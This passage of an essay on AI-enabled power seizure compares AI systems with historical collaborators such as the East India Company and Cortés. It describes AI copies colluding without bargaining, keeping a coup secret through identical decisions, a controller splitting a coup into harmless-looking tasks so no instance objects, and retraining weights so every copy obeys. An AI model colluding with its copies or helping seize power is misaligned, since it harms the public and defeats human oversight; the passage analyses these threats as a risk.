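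Replacing people would also take time. AI already does much programming and office work, but armies still need human soldiers, and power stations and chip factories need human staff. A president who replaced only officials would still have to persuade soldiers to arrest opponents. The need for human cooperation is therefore likely to weaken one profession at a time, and losing this restraint in the police and armed forces would matter most.

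### Where the comparison with people fails

The bankers, soldiers and princes who helped the East India Company had their own interests, so the Company had to bargain for their help. An AI system that relied on copies of itself could avoid much of this bargaining. The copies would need no pay, and they might all have the same aim. They also wouldn't have to share the gains afterwards, so they would lack a common reason for allies to turn on one another.

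Copies may also refuse or comply together. The plot of 200 people, each with a 2 per cent chance of revealing it, was very unlikely to stay secret. If 200 copies with the same 2 per cent chance always made the same decision, their plot would stay secret 98 per cent of the time. Real copies fall between these two cases, since they don't always behave alike.

Human plotters also risk discovery because the people they rely on can share information. A clerk who notices a strange order can ask a colleague about it, and together they may work out what is going on. An AI instance that sees only its own small task, and forgets it afterwards, may have no such opportunity. Whoever controls the system could divide a coup into harmless-looking tasks so that no instance saw enough to object.

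The comparison can also overstate the danger. Clive acted for a chartered company, and Cortés could claim to represent a king, which helped him gain an audience with the emperor. AI systems have no comparable standing, and they depend on computers that people own and can switch off. Similarity between copies can even protect against a coup, since a model that reliably refuses to help with one will refuse in thousands of offices at once. But a leader who controls the model's weights may be able to retrain it once and make every copy obey, rather than having to persuade or replace 200 unwilling officials one by one.
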